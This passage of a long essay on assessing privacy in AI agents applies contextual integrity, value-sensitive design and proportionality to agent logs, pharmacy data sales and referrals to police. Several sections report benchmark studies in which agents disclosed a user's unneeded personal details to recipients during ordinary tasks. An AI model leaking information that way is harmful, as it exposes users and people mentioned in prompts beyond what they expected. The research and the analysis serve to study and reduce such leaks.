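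| Job site | Broker | User | Name, job wanted, identifier | Shared with the user's agreement, to find more vacancies | Conforms |
| Broker | Employer | User | Name and probable use of an antidepressant | Sold without the user's knowledge | Breach |

This flow breaks the pharmacy's norm of confidentiality, under which information about a customer's medicine may leave the pharmacy only for the customer's own care or in a form that identifies nobody. The pharmacy removed the customer's name, but the information could still identify the customer because the job site attached a name to the same identifier. The pharmacy may have believed that removing the name was enough.

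The agent should show each company a different identifier, which would repair both breaches. The broker would then know that somebody had ordered an antidepressant and that a named person wanted an office job, but nothing would connect the two. Both companies could still report a misbehaving agent, because the deployer could look up the account behind either identifier.

Other obvious changes work less well. The job site cannot leave out the applicant's name, because an employer has to know whom to invite. A consent box in the pharmacy's terms would formally change the transmission principle, but the employer would still learn about the antidepressant. A ban on selling pharmacy records would work, but the agent's designer cannot impose one. Separate identifiers help only if the records share no cryptographic key or e-mail address.

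Nobody who examined the job site alone would have found a problem, and someone who examined the pharmacy could easily have missed one. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) calls such harms compositional. It defines them as harms in which every step is lawful, every step is necessary for the harm to occur, and the whole chain breaks the norms of the setting where the information started. Whether the sales in the table are lawful depends on the country, but the same reasoning applies to them.

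KC and colleagues give a hypothetical example that involves no shared identifier. A cancer survivor tells a chatbot about a fear that the illness will return. National law lets the survivor withhold the old diagnosis from an insurer. Later the chatbot, which has a memory feature, helps with an insurance form. Its draft answers mention regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. The word "cancer" never appears, so a search of the form for the diagnosis would find nothing.

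### What a sensitivity label misses

Many privacy rules sort data by sensitivity, with health data near the top. In the table, such a rule would flag the order to the pharmacy, which is entirely proper. It would probably ignore the identifier, which causes the harm, because the identifier is a meaningless string of characters. Sensitivity describes only the information type, and here the problem lies in the recipient and the transmission principle.

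AI agents often make the same mistake. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents access to an invented user's messages, calendar, shopping and other applications, and set each one 117 everyday tasks. Each task required the agent to share some items with a particular recipient and leave out others. In one example, the user asked the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent also sent the user's personal shopping, including soap and socks. These items were hardly sensitive, but the colleague had no reason to see them.

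Twelve of the 15 agents disclosed something they should have left out in more than half of the tasks, and the average was 67.9%. Goel and Gurevych had searched for tasks on which other models failed, so these figures are a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. The differences between agents are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 97% of the tasks but leaked in 98%, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 81% and leaked in 14%, which shows that an agent can do most of its work while leaking much less often.

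### Applying the test to oversight

An assessor can use the same five parameters to describe the flow of records to an investigator. Suppose a pharmacy regulator suspects that someone used an agent to forge a prescription, and uses a legal power to make the deployer name the account behind that one order. The regulator is a recipient with a recognised role, and the transmission principle is compulsion for a specific investigation, much as when a doctor reports a disease.

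Now suppose the deployer sends the regulator every customer's orders each night. The subject, sender, recipient and information type can all stay the same. Only the transmission principle has changed, because the regulator now receives data routinely instead of requesting it about a suspected offence. This change replaces an inquiry into one order with surveillance of everyone who uses the service. The theory explains what is wrong with the nightly transfer, but deciding how much information an investigation justifies also requires a judgement of proportionality.

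*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), a report on a March 2026 workshop of thirty experts, proposes checking whether developers, regulators, affected users and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. Under contextual integrity, each recipient needs a separate row in the table, with its own information type and transmission principle.

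### Measuring norms with vignettes

An assessor can look for norms in laws, professional codes and everyday practice, or ask people about them. Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, adapted a survey method called the factorial vignette for this purpose. Researchers randomly vary the parameters in short descriptions of information flows, and respondents rate how appropriate each flow is. Kumar and colleagues reproduce one vignette from a survey in the United States and the Netherlands, in which Instagram acquires a year of data on someone's physical activity to infer their political views for a national database.

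For the pharmacy example, a researcher could combine five recipients, six types of information and four transmission principles into 120 vignettes. Each respondent might rate 30 chosen at random. If flows to employers scored much lower on average than flows to doctors, across the same types of information and transmission principles, the difference would be due to the recipient. A survey with only the question "How sensitive is your prescription?" could not show this, because each respondent would imagine a recipient without saying which.

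In *Measuring Privacy* (2016), Martin and Nissenbaum found that ratings of "sensitive" information conceal the influence of other factors. Their later surveys found that people also have expectations about the use of public records and of location data collected in public places, which a simple division into public and private would leave unprotected. In 2018, Apthorpe and colleagues applied contextual integrity to smart-home devices by surveying people about the information flows these devices create. Charts of the answers can show which parameters influence people most.

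*The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises several recent surveys about AI that researchers presented at a meeting on contextual integrity in June 2026. In one, Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo asked 500 people about 96 scenarios involving large language models. People's judgments of a flow's privacy depended most on how appropriate the flow seemed. This supports contextual integrity, though perhaps not strongly, since the two questions are close in meaning. Answers also varied substantially between individuals and between contexts, so an average may suggest a shared norm where there isn't one.

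Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people about what AI systems infer or predict about them. Respondents found it more appropriate to share conclusions about the present or near future than predictions about the distant future, especially when the predictions concerned identity or major life events. Different norms may therefore apply to a broker's guess that someone takes an antidepressant and its forecast that they will be ill in ten years, even if the broker bases both on the same order.

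### Why majority acceptance is not legitimacy

Surveys are a useful check on companies. In a comment to a US government agency, Shvartzshnaider argued that makers of smart-home products should study what their customers expect, because laws and industry practice may lag behind most people's expectations. But a survey can establish only what people expect, and Nissenbaum's definition also requires norms to be legitimate.

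People may accept a practice because they have no choice. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 American high-school students about the software their schools require. Most were comfortable with teachers and parents seeing their academic data and tended to trust any product the school had chosen. About half felt uneasy about software that tracks their devices and behaviour. Chanenson and Chetty warned that some of the apparent acceptance may be compliance. In Ingber and Andalibi's survey, however, respondents who were more resigned to losing their privacy rated the information flows as less appropriate. Resigned people may go along with a practice while telling a researcher that it is wrong, so surveys are better evidence of their views than clicks on an "accept" button.

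The people harmed may also not be in the majority. Suppose 80% of respondents think employers should be able to check applicants' medicines. If most of them take none, they are approving a practice that will harm other people. One of the people Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected to benefit from sharing fitness data with insurers, but opposed it because others would be penalised.

### When no norm exists yet

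Agents are too new for people to have agreed on what a shopping agent may tell a shop, whereas doctors have had centuries to settle what they may repeat. King raised this difficulty in a study of genetic tests sold directly to consumers, objecting that contextual integrity cannot fully explain why people disclose information where norms are still emerging. Customers in the study had not experienced a breach, but they still faced risks because a person's genetic data connect to other people's.

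Kumar and colleagues reply that a practice can fail the later steps of the heuristic even if nobody has yet experienced a violation. The current version makes this explicit, since a gap in the norms leads to evaluation just as a breach does. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the evaluation depend mostly on values and purposes, on which people disagree more than they do about established norms. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, also note that the theory can be used to test a flow against a norm but not to determine what the norm should be. American health law, for example, limits who may see a medical record but does not specify which nurse in a clinic may read a particular patient's. An assessment should therefore name the person or body that decides.

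In the meantime, an assessor can start from the context that the agent enters. For example, a pharmacy still has a duty of confidentiality when software places the order. The identifier that goes with the order has no precedent, so the assessor has to evaluate it from scratch.

### One agent in several contexts

Most people keep their contexts apart easily because they see their doctor and their manager in different places, but an AI agent may open medical letters and a work calendar within the same second. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a task into steps and describes each step as an information flow with its own five parameters.

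In one of the 62 scenarios, a fictional user called Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant searches her calendar for meetings she will miss, and the search also returns a fertility appointment. Even if the assistant leaves the appointment out of its message, it has received information it did not need.

Across seven models, the final message or action contained something inappropriate in 24–40% of the scenarios. Counting every step raised this to 82–94%. A language model made these judgements. A simpler keyword count gave lower figures, such as 61% instead of 92% for GPT-4.1, and all the scenarios involve one invented person, so the exact rates may not be reliable. Still, both methods found many more problems during the task than at its end.

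This matters especially for activity logs, because a full log stores what the calendar returned. Emma's fertility appointment would remain on the deployer's servers even though her manager never heard about it. An assessor who read only the agent's messages would approve the service without seeing that its log holds the information the agent rightly withheld.

The method answers the objection that an agent has no single context, because each step can have its own. But it takes far more work, and it becomes difficult when an agent keeps information from earlier tasks. KC and colleagues describe a user who shares medical details to get health advice and later asks the same system to draft an e-mail to a colleague. If those details influence the e-mail, they have moved from one context to another, even though no company has passed them to another company.

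### Unjust norms and convenient contexts

Some entrenched norms are bad. If employers in a trade have always asked women whether they plan to have children, an agent that supplies the answer conforms to existing practice. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte argue that privileged people often have the most say in setting norms, and that contextual integrity assumes everyone in a context will suffer equally from a violation. Kumar and colleagues concede that the five parameters do not cover race, gender or class, but reply that the later steps, on power, fairness and justice, are meant to reveal unequal effects.

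The reply works for a practice that breaches a norm but is weaker for one that conforms. The current heuristic stops once a practice is found to conform, so an assessor would never go on to evaluate the employer's question about children. Nissenbaum's requirement that norms be legitimate should catch this, but only if the assessor checks the norm as well as the flow. It is safer to evaluate a flow even when it conforms, at least if the people it concerns had little say in the norm or object to it.

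Assessors can also reach the answer they want by choosing the context. A pharmacy might describe an order for an antidepressant as online shopping, where companies routinely trade information about purchases, while the customer would call it health care. The meaning of "context" became worth disputing when the term entered policy. Nissenbaum wrote *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* in response to the Privacy Bill of Rights that the Obama White House published in 2012. Companies can take the word to mean a platform, an industry or a business model, whereas Nissenbaum uses it to mean a social domain.

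Selling profiles is normal by definition if the context is the data broker's business model, but it has to serve patients if the context is health care. Defining contexts as social domains rules out the most self-serving descriptions, but it does not decide between two real domains. Selling medicine, for example, belongs to both commerce and health care. An assessor can test the flow under both descriptions and, if the results differ, explain why one should prevail. For the pharmacy, the prescription is a good reason to choose health care, because the customer could not have bought the medicine without a doctor.

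At the June symposium, Noah Apthorpe described a subtler form of this problem, "context gaming", in which a company shapes what its users expect. Misleading screen designs can make an unusual flow seem ordinary, and the company can then cite users' expectations to justify it. Apthorpe proposes combining contextual integrity with data minimisation, the GDPR's limit on what an organisation may collect, because the two tests have different weaknesses. A company that manipulates expectations may still be unable to show that it needs the data, and one that defines its purpose so broadly that everything seems necessary may still violate the norms. In the pharmacy example, both tests rule out an identifier that follows customers to a job site, because customers do not expect it and the pharmacy does not need it.

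### The 2026 dispute over agents

Participants at the symposium disagreed about whether contextual integrity needs revision for AI agents. In the opening discussion, whose panel included Nissenbaum, several speakers said the theory suits the problem well because it is based on flows and shared norms rather than individual consent. They thought agents might require new ways of mapping flows. The symposium report concludes that agents make it harder to keep contexts separate but don't necessarily create entirely new problems. It also records repeated doubts about whether the theory is sufficient.

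Several speakers proposed additions. Ingber and Andalibi would consider time, since people judge a distant prediction differently from a current fact. Yuxing Yang suggested including the subject's age, although audience members doubted that age could be separated from culture and platform design. Gumusel and Sanfilippo want to replace a single verdict with a range of probabilities, because the same flow may look acceptable to one person and risky to another.

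Sophia Wushanley challenged Nissenbaum's account of privacy. Wushanley argued that disputes about privacy are often about whether to stop a flow of information, and that it is more honest to admit that a doctor who reports an infection reduces the patient's privacy for a good reason. On Nissenbaum's account, an appropriate report does not reduce the patient's privacy. Both views would usually permit the same report, but only Wushanley's counts a loss of privacy. This is an advantage for judging oversight mechanisms, because an assessor who counts a loss has a reason to keep looking for a way to reduce it.

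The case for new parameters is less convincing. A transmission principle can include a time limit, such as "for this order only", a forecast can be its own information type, and a child can be a subject in a different role from an adult. A range of probabilities may describe public opinion better than an average does, but an assessor still has to approve or reject the identifier.

It is harder to decide who the agent is. Kumar and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a technology can count as a sender or recipient. Speakers in the opening discussion warned that the word "agent" can hide who is acting and whose interests the software serves. The table for the pharmacy example has this flaw because it treats the agent as the user's messenger. The deployer that runs the agent received both the prescription and the job application, and its log may contain them under one account. The table should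 list the deployer as a recipient, with a transmission principle specifying what it may do with each record. Otherwise, an assessor could insist on separate identifiers to keep a data broker from joining the two records, but overlook that the deployer already holds both.

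## Finding the affected people and the values in conflict

A table of information flows describes only information that moves, so it leaves out records that were never kept. The lack of a record may hurt someone who loses money to a scam run through an AI agent. Value-sensitive design instead starts with the affected people and their values.

Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, began developing value sensitive design in the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value broadly as what people consider important in life, but concentrate on values with moral weight, such as privacy, fairness and accountability. They argue that a technology's features suit some values better than others. For example, a shared calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes accountability within an organisation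 easy but privacy difficult.

### Three investigations that correct one another

In a conceptual investigation, a team works out whom a design affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, the team studies people, for instance through interviews, surveys or observation. In a technical investigation, it examines the technology, either to find out which values an existing design supports or to create one that supports them better. Friedman and Hendry explain in *Value Sensitive Design* (2019) that a team can begin with any of these and should revise each in light of the others.

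An early project on web cookies shows how this works. Cookies are small files that websites store in a browser, often to recognise returning visitors. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues first asked what counts as informed consent to a cookie. They settled on five criteria: the browser must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them, be competent to decide, decide freely and have a clear chance to refuse.

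They then used these criteria to examine Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999. Users gained more ways to see and decline cookies over that period, but both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither explained what harm a cookie might do. The team therefore added a sidebar to the Mozilla browser that listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a company other than the one running the site. Clicking a cookie opened its controls.

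Trials during this work showed that people who face constant requests for consent may stop paying attention and agree to something serious by habit. The original definition didn't address this, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Friedman and colleagues present the project as a proof of concept. It shows that evidence from users can change what designers mean by a value, but it doesn't show that another team would have missed the problem without the method. A deployer that asked users to approve every field in an agent's log would soon run into the same problem.

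### The people an agent's log affects

Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected without using it. Designers often forget the indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients' privacy.

The table below applies this distinction to a log of purchases made by consumer agents. The table's entries are guesses that would need checking in interviews.

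| Group | Relation to the log | What they may need from it | How it may harm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Direct | Proof of what they asked for | A profile of their private life |
| The deployer's staff | Direct | Records for repairing faults | Blame for a fault in someone else's system |
| Investigators | Direct | A reliable sequence of events | False confidence in an incomplete record |
| People mentioned in prompts | Indirect | A way to find and correct what it contains | Exposure of facts they never chose to share |
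| Shop workers who deal with agents | Indirect | Proof that they handled an order properly | A timed record of their working day |
| Victims of fraud | Indirect | Evidence that lasts until they notice the loss | Further exposure of their details during an inquiry |

These categories describe roles, so one person can belong to several. Friedman and Hendry give the example of a police officer who drives a patrol car with a video camera and might appear in a colleague's recording while out walking off duty. A shop worker may use an agent at home and object to what agents record at work. A fraud victim who obtains an extract from the log becomes a direct stakeholder.

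Almost anyone could be mentioned in somebody's prompt, so the list of affected people needs a limit. Friedman and colleagues advise prioritizing indirect stakeholders whom a design affects strongly, and large groups that it affects somewhat. Fraud victims qualify because their losses can be severe, and people mentioned in prompts qualify mainly because there are so many of them.

Asking indirect stakeholders can change the result. In one of the team's studies, a large screen in an office showed a live view of the plaza outside. The researchers measured whether the view helped the office workers, and also surveyed 750 people who walked through the plaza and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. Men in the plaza expressed more concern than men who had watched the screen, so a study of the office workers alone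 would have understated the objection.

### When accountability means traceability

Friedman and colleagues list accountability versus privacy as a typical conflict between values. They define accountability as the properties that let someone trace an action uniquely to a person, group or institution, and privacy as a person's claim or right to determine what others learn about them. By these definitions, a log that makes users more accountable will nearly always give them less privacy.

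A conceptual investigation can examine how the values are defined before anyone accepts that they conflict. If accountability means that somebody must explain an action and answer for it, the deployer can often do this without anyone tracing the user, as when an agent buys the wrong printer because of a software fault. Tracing a purchase to the user matters when the user is the suspected wrongdoer, which is a much narrower purpose.

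Interviews can narrow the conflict further. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" repeatedly. They imagine an older person who dislikes a video system in the home. When asked why, the person might say that relatives may know someone is visiting, since it stops them worrying, but not who the visitor is. A sensor that reported a visit without a picture would reassure the relatives and keep the visitor's identity private. This is the same step as lowering the level of attribution, and designers can learn from the interview which level to choose.

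*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes a more systematic version, in which researchers vary the detail or reach of the information. In one study of public records, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, city, neighbourhood, home address and full name. An assessor could ask the same question about searches of an agent log by shop, date, account and any name that appears in a prompt.

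Ease of access matters even when the records stay the same. American campaign contributions have long been public, but people once had to travel to a civic building to read them. Friedman and Hendry argue that this effort kept transparency and privacy in balance, and that putting the records online disturbs that balance. They leave open whether the new balance is better. Adding a search box to an agent log would have a similar effect.

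### From a value to a requirement

Engineers cannot build "accountability" into a system until someone says what the system has to do. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy for this purpose, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In rules on keeping hens, for example, animal welfare is the value, enough living space is the norm, and a minimum floor area per bird is the requirement. Each level makes the one above it more specific, and each norm or requirement must serve something above it.

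Contestability, for example, is the value of being able to dispute a decision and have somebody reconsider it. Suppose a user asks an agent for a washing machine under €500 and the agent buys one for €900. A suitable norm is that people can dispute an agent's purchase with evidence that the other side cannot withhold. That norm requires the user to hold a receipt showing the instruction, the order, the price and any approval. The deployer should sign the receipt so that others can detect later changes.

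Reading the hierarchy upwards, from each field to the norm and value it serves, helps remove unnecessary fields. The receipt should include the €500 limit because the dispute depends on it. It can omit the rest of the conversation, in which the user mentioned a new baby, because that serves neither the norm nor the value.

The receipt also eases the conflict between contestability and privacy, which looked unavoidable at the top of the hierarchy. If the user already holds the evidence for a dispute, the deployer no longer needs to keep the whole conversation for disputes. Without the receipt, a deployer might say that it has to keep every conversation for contestability but delete them all for privacy.

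However, the same value can support different norms, and a small change in the norm can lead to a very different system. If the team had written that "the deployer can settle disputes from its records", a two-year archive of every conversation would have met the requirement. Users would then have to rely on the deployer for evidence against it. An assessor should therefore examine the norms as closely as the finished design.

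The team also has to test each requirement on the other stakeholders. Someone whose stolen card was used to buy the washing machine has no receipt, so the deployer may have to keep a short record of the order and the account that placed it. A user who shares an e-mail address with a controlling partner may want the receipt inside the app instead. The hierarchy does not reveal these problems, because it starts from a value rather than a list of people.

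### Features that a few people strongly oppose

Friedman and colleagues describe a way for a team to narrow down several possible designs using value dams and value flows. The team first removes value dams, which are features that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. It then gives priority to value flows, which are the remaining features that many stakeholders want. (The term doesn't refer to flows of information.) Researchers have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7–10%, but Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open question. For a value flow, they specify only "a good percentage" of stakeholders.

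Jessica Miller and colleagues used the method in a 2007 study at a large software company that was introducing CodeCOOP, a system for employees to share code and answer one another's questions. The system brought reputation, privacy and awareness of colleagues' activities into conflict. A programmer may fear looking incompetent for asking a simple question but want credit for contributing useful code.

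According to Friedman and colleagues, Miller's team used employees' objections and preferences to choose both technical features and company rules. The features included anonymous posts and feedback on how often people used a contribution. The rules covered whether and how managers would reward contributors in annual performance reviews. This combination also suits agent logs, because workers often fear what a manager will do with a record, and changing the record's format can't settle that fear.

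The percentages depend on how the team groups respondents. The table below uses an invented survey of 200 people to show how many in each group strongly oppose each of four features of an agent log.

| Feature | 100 users | 40 shop workers | 40 people mentioned in prompts | 20 fraud victims | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full prompts for a year | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 12 (6%) |
| Record the shop worker's name | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 (5.5%) |
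| Delete every record after a day | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 (5%) |
| Give the user a receipt | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 (1.5%) |

Every feature would pass with a threshold of 7% of all respondents. But a fifth of the people mentioned in prompts strongly oppose keeping the prompts, a quarter of the shop workers oppose recording their names, and 40% of the fraud victims oppose deletion after a day. Applying the threshold to each group separately would remove all three features and leave the receipt. Assessors should generally apply it separately, because the users of a service will usually outnumber any group it affects indirectly.

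With separate thresholds, seven fraudsters among the 100 users could veto a record that would expose them, so the team has to ask people for their reasons. A shop worker who fears that an angry customer will find them online has a much better reason to object than a seller who wants to avoid complaints, although both would tick "strongly oppose".

### Phones that report to parents

A location report can help a parent find a teenager after a car crash, but it also lets the parent track the teenager on an ordinary evening out. In *Parenting from the Pocket*, Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010) studied this conflict in mobile safety apps for parents and teenagers.

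The researchers first wrote value scenarios, which are short stories about how a technology might affect people if many of them used it for a long time. They then interviewed American teenagers and parents and showed them rough mock-ups of possible features. According to the 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues, participants first imagined being the parent of a teenager who uses the application, and then the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent uses it. A parent who welcomes reports about their own child may feel differently when another family's phone reveals where that child is. That child is in much the same position as someone mentioned in another person's prompt.

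The team used value dams and flows to identify when the application should not collect certain data about teenagers or pass them to parents. One of its proposals was to keep information private in ordinary situations but reveal it immediately in an emergency. This keeps most of the safety benefit and removes much of the everyday surveillance. The proposal restricts when parents can see a teenager's location without making the location less precise.

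A deployer could similarly seal agent logs until someone reports fraud. The protection then depends on who can declare an emergency. If a parent can do so at any moment without the teenager's knowledge, the app still allows constant tracking. Alerting the teenager each time would reveal misuse but not prevent it. The interviews also examined what families found acceptable rather than whether the design would make anyone safer.

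### WITNESS inside the C2PA standard

In most value-sensitive design projects, designers start the work and invite other people in. WITNESS, the human rights organisation behind the content credentials scenarios, itself joined C2PA when companies formed the coalition in 2021. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes what WITNESS achieved there.

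WITNESS first helped write the coalition's guiding principles, which refer to privacy, the needs of users around the world and the need to review the specifications for possible misuse. These principles gave its later objections more weight, because if a proposed feature threatened privacy, WITNESS could cite a commitment the members had already made.

WITNESS also successfully pushed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it co-chairs. The group's assessment lists 38 potential harms, including denial of important services, human rights violations and physical or emotional harm, and proposes actions against each. To inform this work, WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. It also helped write a public explanation of the standard so that people without technical training could understand it well enough to comment.

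The companies that build products kept most of their freedom, because C2PA's guidance on matters such as giving creators control over their personal information is not binding and no formal mechanism enforces it. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory write that it is too early to tell whether C2PA will give the harms they identified real priority over commercial pressures. They also warn that a company could cite the guidance as proof that it had addressed human rights concerns while ignoring its recommendations.

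WITNESS wanted an independent body that could recommend action against harmful products, including revoking their certificates, even if the products met the technical rules. In June 2025 this was still a proposal. Other standards organisations do even less after publishing a standard. "We are not the Protocol Police" is a maxim at the IETF, where Kühlewind and Birkholz have proposed their trace design.

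WITNESS's own staff wrote this account. They have an interest in showing that participation was worthwhile, but they are frank about its limits. They document new principles, a new committee and new guidance, but give no example of a technical requirement that C2PA changed because of the harm assessment. The filmmaker scenario that WITNESS published a year later depends on a default setting, and optional guidance leaves that kind of choice to each company.

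WITNESS also had advantages that few affected groups share. It got involved before the rules were fixed, had years of experience with tools for verifying video, and could pay staff to attend, although it describes its resources as insufficient. A fraud victim or a shop worker would need a similar organisation to represent them in the design of agent identifiers.

### Three objections and the replies

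Critics say that value-sensitive design identifies values without explaining how to rank them. Brey (2009) classes it as an approach within computer science rather than ethics. Friedman and Hendry report that some moral philosophers, including van de Poel, find its account of values underspecified. They also report that other researchers think it assumes too many universal values and want more room for the views of particular cultures and communities.

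Friedman and Hendry reply that a general method should leave the choice of ethical theory to each project, and they doubt that philosophers will ever settle the disputes between theories. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, has combined the method with the ethics of care, and Cummings with just war theory. Friedman and Hendry add that the method has moral content of its own, because the duty to look for indirect stakeholders gives moral standing to everyone a technology affects.

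The reply is reasonable for a method that people with different convictions have to share, but it helps least when the conflict is hardest to resolve. Suppose keeping full prompts for a year would help 20 fraud victims recover their savings but would also store medical details about 5,000 people. A team that adds up benefits and harms might keep the prompts, while a team that gives each person a right to control their medical information would delete them. They could disagree even if both interviewed the same people equally well, so an assessment should state which ethical theory it used and whether another would have changed the result.

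The choice of participants can also decide the outcome. Defenders respond that designers should explain why they included some groups and left out others, and should separate the project's declared values from their own. The developers of UrbanSim, a computer simulation of urban growth, tended to favour environmental protection, but the project had promised to treat economic development and other aims even-handedly. Friedman and colleagues report that the team scheduled regular design reviews to keep that promise.

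Disclosure lets an outsider notice that a group is missing, but it doesn't bring that group in or ensure that participants speak freely. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that low-level employees may have little control over a system, and recommend letting them contribute with as little risk as possible. For an agent log, that probably means an outside body should recruit and interview the shop workers without telling their employers who said what.

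Small studies can miss an objection by chance. If one person in ten strongly opposes a feature, a random sample of 20 people has a 12% chance of including no opponents (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Hearing no objections in a few interviews is therefore weak evidence that a feature is harmless.

The third objection is that a design method may assume that somebody will build the system. Friedman and Hendry say that a team can decide against building, or recommend an older technology. Their example is electronic voting machines without a reliable chain of custody, which a team might replace with the earlier mechanical, paper-based system. The study of parents' phones applied this idea in part, by identifying data that the application should not collect.

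The method allows a team to stop but gives no rule for when. A team hired by a deployer to design a log has little reason to recommend having none. An assessor can correct for this by including "keep no log" among the options that participants judge. That option needs the same scrutiny as the others. In the invented survey, 40% of fraud victims strongly opposed deleting records after a day, and they would have at least as much reason to oppose never creating them.

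### What the method adds to an analysis of flows

An assessor can use contextual integrity to judge a flow that somebody has already described, and value-sensitive design to find a different one. In the washing machine case, an analysis of flows could show that the deployer should not pass the user's conversation to the shop. It would be less likely to lead to the idea of a receipt, which comes from asking what the buyer needs in a dispute. The assessor can also use each method to check the other. A receipt is a new flow, so the assessor should check who else can read it, such as the controlling partner with the shared e-mail address.

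Value-sensitive design also considers burdens that are not mainly about information. A shop worker may not object to what an agent's log contains but resent spending an hour a day correcting agents' orders. A limit on repeated orders might help, but no change to the flow of information would.

Some conflicts remain however the mechanism is redesigned. Suppose the deployer issues receipts, deletes prompts and keeps only the link between each order and an account. A victim who discovers a fraud after eight months needs that link, but keeping it that long exposes every honest user's purchases to a court order or a thief. Interviews can establish how much each group would lose and how strongly its members feel, but not how much exposure of honest users is acceptable for the sake of one victim's savings.

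## Deciding whether the mechanism is justified

Interviews can show what a fraud victim loses when a deployer deletes a record and how strongly honest users object when the deployer keeps one, but someone still has to decide whether to keep the record. An assessor can divide that decision into five questions and answer them in order.

1. Is the purpose legitimate, and specific enough for someone to check whether the mechanism achieved it?
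2. Does the mechanism serve that purpose in practice?
3. Would a less intrusive design do nearly as well?
4. Compared with that design, is the remaining gain worth the remaining harm?
5. Who receives the gain, and who bears the harm?

Courts use a similar sequence, called proportionality, to judge whether a government may limit a right. The hardest judgements, such as weighing one person's savings against another's privacy, come last, so the assessor can reject the mechanism before reaching them if its purpose is vague or nobody will read the records. A law may settle part of the first question, as the AI Act's logging duties do for high-risk systems, but a duty to keep a log does not justify every field in it.

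### A purpose specific enough to test

Some AI companies look for signs of danger in users' conversations and report what they find to the police without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) calls this proactive referral and describes two cases. In September 2026, Florida authorities arrested a woman for making written threats. She had told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun, and Anthropic had reported her. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not notify the police. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

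Preventing a killing is clearly a legitimate purpose, and it is specific enough that an assessor can ask how many referrals concerned a planned attack and how many of those attacks the police stopped. Most companies publish much broader purposes. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American companies and found that only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks of harm to people. That finding depends on giving OpenAI's safety notice priority over its privacy policy, which also mentions rights and property. Anthropic's terms cover serious harm to property, and Google's and xAI's cover rights, property and safety in general. Almost any disclosure could serve a purpose that broad, so an assessor could never show that the policy had failed.

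Cheon and colleagues would allow a referral only for serious danger to life or physical safety, the standard they find in American rules on breaking medical and other confidences. They would normally also require the harm to be imminent and the target identifiable. A company could depart from these two conditions only under exceptions it has published in advance, for example when a user has obtained a weapon but has not named a date. They place the burden of justification on the company because it moves the conversation out of its original setting and knows how its detection works.

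### Who will read the records

A mechanism with a specific purpose may still achieve nothing. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the assumption that seeing a system makes it possible to govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they describe is that exposure changes little when the organisation has no reason to fear it. Data brokers, for example, have so far proved more powerful than calls for transparency. An organisation can also bury an important record among thousands of trivial ones, and publishing information leaves the work of interpreting it to people who may lack the time or skill. *Transparent to whom* likewise concludes that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience.

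An assessor should ask who will read the records, how soon, and what action that reader can order. The Philadelphia police held the false murder tip for 81 days and learned nothing from it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI knew enough to suspend the account and could have called the police. Storing more conversations would not have fixed the failure to call, but a clearer rule on when to refer users to the police might have. The case doesn't show that a call would have prevented the killings eight months later.

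Regulators may be unable to use the information they receive. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide. If a regulator with two analysts received every consumer agent's logs, it would hold details of millions of people's lives but could investigate only a few deployers. The regulator could do about as well by requiring deployers to keep the logs and answer specific requests.

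Ananny and Crawford also distinguish upwards transparency, which lets a superior observe a subordinate, from downwards transparency, which lets the ruled observe their rulers. A log that shows a deployer what its customers do provides upwards transparency, even if the deployer calls it accountability. The same log can provide downwards transparency if a customer or an independent auditor can use it to find out what the deployer's agent did. If all the expected readers have power over the people in the records, and none has power over the deployer, the mechanism is unlikely to make the deployer answerable.

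### Comparing each design with the next one

Suppose a deployer's agents make purchases for 200,000 users, and criminals use the service to commit 100 frauds a year. The invented figures below show how many of these frauds investigators could solve with each design.

| What the deployer keeps | Frauds solved | Gain over the row above | Additional exposure of honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | – | – |
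| Link between each order and an account, for 90 days | 62 | 52 | Three months of purchases |
| The same link, for 13 months | 80 | 18 | Ten more months of purchases |
| The same link and full conversations, for 13 months | 83 | 3 | Illnesses, family troubles and other people's details |

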